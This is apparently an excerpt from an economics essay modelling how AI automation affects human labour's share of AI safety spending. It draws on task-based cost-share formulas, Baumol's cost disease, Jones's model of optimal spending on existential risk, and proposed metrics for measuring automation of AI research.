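People's share of spending falls as AI systems take on more tasks, but rises as AI labour gets cheaper. If AI systems do 90 per cent of the tasks at a hundredth of the human wage, people receive 53 per cent of the money. Their share falls to 9 per cent if AI systems do 99 per cent of the tasks at the same price, but returns to 50 per cent if the price then falls another hundredfold. It reaches zero only when AI systems do every task (β = 1).

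Whether cheaper AI labour can offset the effect of automation on the human share of spending depends on σ. Once AI systems do most of the work, halving the tasks left to people roughly halves the ratio of spending on human labour to spending on AI labour. To offset that, AI labour has to become four times cheaper at σ = 0.5 and about a thousand times cheaper at σ = 0.9. At σ = 1 or above, no fall in its price is enough.

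Something similar has happened in the American economy. In the January draft of their model of weak links, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, while labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. If all tasks were alike and σ were 0.5, the formula would imply that the cost of machine work relative to human work fell by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5 per cent a year. The calculation is rough because the task figures are ChatGPT's estimates, but it shows how labour's share can barely move while machines take over most tasks.

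As in the two-input model, employment depends on the budget. In the example with 99 per cent automation and the lowest AI price, a developer that keeps its output the same needs only 0.02 per cent of its original human hours. Its total cost falls to 0.04 per cent of the original, so people still receive half the money. If the developer keeps its budget the same and buys far more safety work, it employs people for half the original hours.

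### Baumol's cost disease and the safety budget

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Factories now make far more per worker. Orchestras have to raise wages roughly in line with the rest of the economy or lose their musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If audiences want concerts almost as much as before, the share of spending on concerts rises even though musicians have become no less productive.

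Safety work could play the part of the quartet inside an AI company. As the evidence on automated research suggests, AI may reduce the cost of capability work faster than the cost of safety work. Let η be the elasticity of substitution between the two in the developer's budget, which is separate from the elasticity between tasks. Then

new ratio of safety to capability spending = old ratio × (change in relative price)^(1−η).

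Suppose a developer spends 5 per cent of its budget on safety. The cost of capability work then falls by 90 per cent and the cost of safety work by only 50 per cent, so safety work becomes five times as expensive relative to capability work as it was before. The table shows the result if the total budget stays the same.

| η | Safety cost share | Safety work | Capability work | Safety work per unit of capability work |
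|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 8.3 times | 8.3 times | 100% of original |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 4.2 times | 9.4 times | 45% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0 times | 10 times | 20% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.4 times | 10.4 times | 4% |

At η = 0.5, the safety cost share doubles, but the developer does less than half as much safety work for each unit of capability work. A rising share is therefore weak evidence that safety is keeping pace with capabilities. To maintain the original ratio of safety work to capability work, the developer would need to spend more than a fifth of its budget on safety.

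The task-based model shows how such cost reductions might come about. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour costs a hundredth of the wage, safety work costs half as much when AI systems do about a third of its tasks, and capability work costs a tenth as much when they do about three quarters of its tasks. People would still receive 95 per cent of the safety budget. With the same technology, a developer whose safety work was initially all done by people would double its spending on human safety staff at η = 0.5 and cut it by four fifths at η = 2.

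This comparison leaves out compute for experiments and any growth in the total budget. If the budget grew from $1 billion to $10 billion, a safety cost share of 1 per cent would provide twice as much money as the original 5 per cent.

### What determines the developer's response

A developer treats safety and capability as complements when a new model earns little without accompanying safety work. A regulator may require certain tests before release, or a bank may refuse to buy an agent that its engineers cannot monitor. The developer may also fear damage to its own systems from a misaligned model. Under these conditions, each advance in capability makes safety work more valuable.

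Safety and capability are closer to substitutes when a developer can sell a model without making it safer and a more capable model attracts more customers. Competition often strengthens the incentive to put capability first, because a company that delays a release for further tests may lose sales to a rival. Economists have studied this incentive in models of AI races, including one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. But competition can also favour safety if customers can tell which product is more reliable.

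Companies have reason to spend even less on controls when other people bear some of the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's rule from information security to human review and other controls on AI agents. Under broad assumptions about how protection works, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss it protects against, and is often much lower. If agents cause an expected $100 million of harm a year, the ceiling is $37 million for a company that pays for all of it and $7.4 million for one that pays for a fifth. In a catastrophe, a company's share of the harm could be far smaller, since it cannot lose more than it owns.

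Extra safety work also has to take resources from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes that capability research initially gets 50 per cent, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. A regulator in the model then looks for the cheapest way to reduce the risk of catastrophe during a period of rapid progress that would last 18 months at full speed.

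Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays better models and the point when research compute can go to customers. In the baseline, taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they will receive more than 63.5 per cent of compute once the research is finished. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

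Gan also finds that the developer should do more of the extra safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for longer. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, shifting compute from customers to safety early lowers it to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14 per cent. These starting risks are judgements. The model also has no separate input for human labour, so it can inform forecasts of the share of costs that goes to safety, but not the share that goes to human labour.

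### What published models forecast

There appears to be no published forecast of human labour's share of the cost of safety work. Growth theory provides forecasts for the whole economy, and models of automated research and oversight imply shares for narrower kinds of work. The table lists these two groups separately.

| Model | What it covers | Labour's share | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
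| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | Whole economy | Falls to 0 | Machines eventually do every task |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | Whole economy | Stays near 63% | People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it |
| Jones and Tonetti, incomplete automation | Whole economy | Rises to 100% | People always keep 3% of tasks, and tasks are complements |
| Trammell and Korinek | Whole economy | Falls towards 0 | Machines readily replace workers in production |
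| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | Whole economy | About half after 11.5 years, zero some 80 years later | Machines take over cognitive work long before physical work |
| *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* | Whole economy | 1 − β | The elasticity between tasks is 1 |
| Tadepalli (implied) | AI research | 34% at 90% automation, 1% at 99% | σ is 0.61, with 99 AI hours for each human hour |
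| EleutherAI (share of work, not of cost) | Safety monitoring | 1% when AI labour is 100 times human labour | People and AI systems are perfect substitutes, and human labour stays fixed |

The figures for Tadepalli's model come from applying the task-based formula to its parameters, assuming that people and AI systems are paid in proportion to what an extra hour of their work adds. EleutherAI's 1 per cent would also be a cost share if the developer paid people and AI systems equally for the same amount of monitoring.

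Jones and Tonetti obtain capital shares from 0 to 100 per cent from one model by changing what happens to the last 3 per cent of tasks. In the scenario with incomplete automation, machines become so productive that their work costs almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. In the baseline, the opposing effects on the capital share nearly cancel, leaving it at about 37 per cent. That figure depends on the curve that Jones and Tonetti chose for how machine productivity varies between tasks, so it is not a general law.

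A forecast of labour's share in the whole economy is a poor guide to its share in AI safety work. Workers can move from automated industries to others, which keeps labour's share of national income up even if its share in one occupation collapses. AI developers also have a reason to keep independent human checkers that hardly applies to most of the economy.

### How a small share can go with high pay

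In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) explains why labour's share is a poor guide to wage levels. He uses "full automation" to mean that machines can produce everything people consume without human help, at less than the present cost of human labour. Almost any economic model then predicts much higher output and a much smaller labour share. Total pay is output multiplied by that share, so it can rise or fall. If output rises a thousandfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 0.6 per cent, the same number of workers earn ten times as much.

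Trammell also examines the argument that nobody will pay a person well for work that a robot can do for the price of some electricity. This holds for a single line of work, because a large supply of cheap labour lowers the value of each additional hour. It does not necessarily hold for the whole economy, where more robots also mean more output and more demand for the work people do. Safety work is a single line of work, so people whose tasks AI takes over cannot count on economy-wide growth to protect their pay in that job.

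The effect also varies between kinds of worker. Trammell considers an economy with two groups of workers who do different types of labour and cannot switch because their talents differ or retraining takes too long. Automation can raise pay for the group whose labour still complements machines and lower it for the other, even if the second group includes almost everyone. On a safety team, experienced overseers might belong to the first group and people who label test results to the second.

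Overseers take years to train, and automating junior work removes some of that training, so their supply cannot grow quickly. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on safety and gives 1 per cent of it to 100 overseers. Each overseer then costs $1 million a year, even though labour's share of the budget is tiny. The developer might pay that much because each overseer makes a very large amount of AI work usable.

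A shortage of overseers would also raise the human cost share. In the earlier case, AI systems do 99 per cent of tasks at a hundredth of the wage, and people receive 9 per cent of the money. If competition for overseers quadruples their pay, the developer cuts their hours by 45 per cent to produce the same output, but its wage bill more than doubles and the human cost share rises to 17 per cent. High pay also gives the developer a stronger reason to automate the remaining tasks. If AI systems eventually do those tasks well enough, the shortage ends and pay falls again.

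*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* models a related pattern for the whole economy. Each job is a bundle of core tasks, and a person keeps the job as long as at least one of those tasks needs a human. As automation spreads, fewer such jobs remain and total labour income can shrink, while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. Under this definition, an overseer whose only remaining core task is to approve a model for release would still count as fully employed.

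Wages may also rise before they fall. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work and intelligence work, meaning anything a person could do remotely. As AI takes over intelligence work, it first makes everyone more productive and then crowds people into physical jobs, so wages rise and later fall in the baseline simulation. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages instead keep rising throughout automation and then level off. Most safety work is intelligence work, so safety staff would be among those who have to move to physical jobs, and an early rise in their pay might not last.

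### How much a society should spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much society as a whole should spend on AI safety. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which exceeds a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

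In the model, a society spends a fraction b of its GDP on safety each year for T years, after which it faces a single risk of extinction. In simplified notation,

risk = p × [1 − m + m × (1 − ξ)^(bT)].

Here p is the risk without any spending, and m is the fraction of it that spending could remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. Society increases spending, b, until the last dollar is worth as much in reduced risk as it would have been in consumption. In the baseline, p is 1 per cent, m and ξ are both 0.5, and T is 10 years. The best b is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

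The next table changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter (baseline) | Lower value | Best spending | Higher value | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Removable fraction (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
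| Years before the risk (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

These results count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size, whose lives are worth twice as much because they have longer to live, raises the best budget to 29.5 per cent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0 to 2 per cent. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs but zero in a third, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The average is therefore a poor guide for anyone confident that the risk is very low or that money cannot reduce it.

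Automation would enter this model through ξ, the effectiveness of safety spending, since cheaper AI labour lets each dollar buy more safety work. The best budget rises from 7.2 to 15.8 per cent of GDP as ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, then falls to 12.5 per cent at 0.8. Solving Jones's equation for spending ten times as effective as in the baseline gives a budget of about 5 per cent, enough to remove 97 per cent of the removable risk. Automated safety research could therefore justify a larger budget at first, by making the work worth doing, and a smaller one later, once most of the problem is solved.

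The model does not distinguish between people, AI labour and compute, so it has no human cost share. Gilson (2026), introducing an interview with Jones, describes the spending as money diverted from the AI race to safety research, which also leaves open who would do the work. This omission matters because the sums are so large. One per cent of American GDP, about $290 billion a year, would pay for 290,000 people at $1 million each, including overheads. That is nearly 800 times the number of safety staff that Olson's column counted at four leading companies. A society that tried to spend this much soon would have to buy mostly compute and AI labour, or spend years training people, and the spending might be much more or less effective than Jones assumes.

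Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the total. Even if the risk is only about 1 per cent, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. Actual spending on safety and alignment research is close to zero as a share of GDP. But the 10 per cent figure is the value of removing the risk completely, whereas Jones allows for spending that removes only part of it.

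Neither result predicts what a company will spend. Jones notes that AI developers' decisions have very large effects on other people, so the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would raise the cost of capability work, and also of safety work done by AI unless that work were exempt.

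### What developers spend now

Developers publish too little data to show what share of their safety spending goes to human labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending, but their estimate covers all research, not just safety, and includes the compute for experiments. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include training and internal work of every kind, so the amount spent on safety cannot be calculated from this figure.

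Commitments to fund AI safety work are easier to find than accounts of actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The two percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of compute and the second is a share of whole budgets. Neither the pledge nor the proposal specifies how much should be spent on staff.

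In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting by leading developers on the share of their research that AI has automated. Developers also do not regularly report how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

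A few more figures would allow a first estimate of the human cost share. Suppose a developer has 250 safety staff who cost $1 million each, and spends 8 per cent of its $10 billion compute bill on safety monitoring. It spends $250 million on people and $800 million on monitoring by AI, so the human cost share is about 24 per cent. The 8 per cent is within the range Scripps News reported for Anthropic, but the other numbers are invented. If the staff cost $500,000 each, the share would be 14 per cent.

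### Metrics that would pin down the models

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and development, and the effects on progress and oversight. The metrics were not designed for these economic models, but several correspond closely to the models' parameters.

| Metric | What it would help to measure | Main weakness |
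|---|---|---|
| Compute costs as a share of research spending | Human cost share and, with other data, σ | Also rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Compute by type of use | AI labour (M) and compute for experiments (E) | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Researchers' time by activity | Hours left on each task and review time (v) | Software misses work done away from a screen |
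| Headcount by team | Human labour (H) in safety and capability research | Also changes with funding and strategy |
| Staff surveys by team | How much AI speeds up each kind of research | People may misjudge their own productivity |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Audit fraction (f) and the faults that reviewers miss | Some defects stay hidden |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The company's own minimum of human labour | Staff may approve actions without looking closely |

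The first metric, the capital share, is the cost of compute for research and development divided by all research and development spending, including pay. Chan and colleagues consider it easy to collect because companies already keep the necessary accounts. Subtracting the capital share from 100 per cent gives an upper limit on the human cost share, since the remainder also includes other costs. The capital share does not show how much of the compute replaces people, because it combines the compute that runs AI researchers with the compute for experiments. The second metric separates these two uses.

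One can calculate σ from the human cost share, β and the relative price of AI labour. Suppose AI systems do 90 per cent of a team's safety tasks and cost a hundredth as much per hour as people. If people receive 53 per cent of the spending on labour, the cost-share formula implies that σ is 0.5. At 25 per cent, σ is about 0.76, and at 10 per cent it is 1. The calculation assumes that the tasks are equally important and that the developer has chosen the cheapest mix. The human cost share alone is not enough, because wider automation and cheaper AI labour can offset each other's effects on it, as they nearly did in the American economy.

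Time records could supply some of the missing information. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify researchers' on-screen work, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. If hours spent on coding fell while hours spent on review rose, that would be evidence that AI had taken over coding and people had moved to oversight. Dividing the hours of review by the number of items reviewed would give v. Employees might object to the monitoring, and a developer would have to protect their privacy.

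Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might hire more researchers even as AI takes over most of their old tasks. This makes headcount alone hard to interpret, but data on pay would help to distinguish this case from slow automation. If headcount stayed level while pay rose sharply for the people who do the final checks, those checks would probably be the weak link.

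Comparing safety with capability research would require companies to report most of these figures by team. Chan and colleagues recommend breaking down headcount and staff surveys this way, but their capital share measure covers all AI research. A company could report a rising capital share because it had automated capability research, while its safety work still depended almost entirely on people.

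Some of the data is commercially sensitive, especially how a company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. They also warn that outsiders may struggle to verify the figures, and that companies might understate automation to avoid regulation. Most of the metrics record automation only after it has happened. If a single human task is holding back the rest, automating it could greatly accelerate research while barely changing the measured share of automated tasks.
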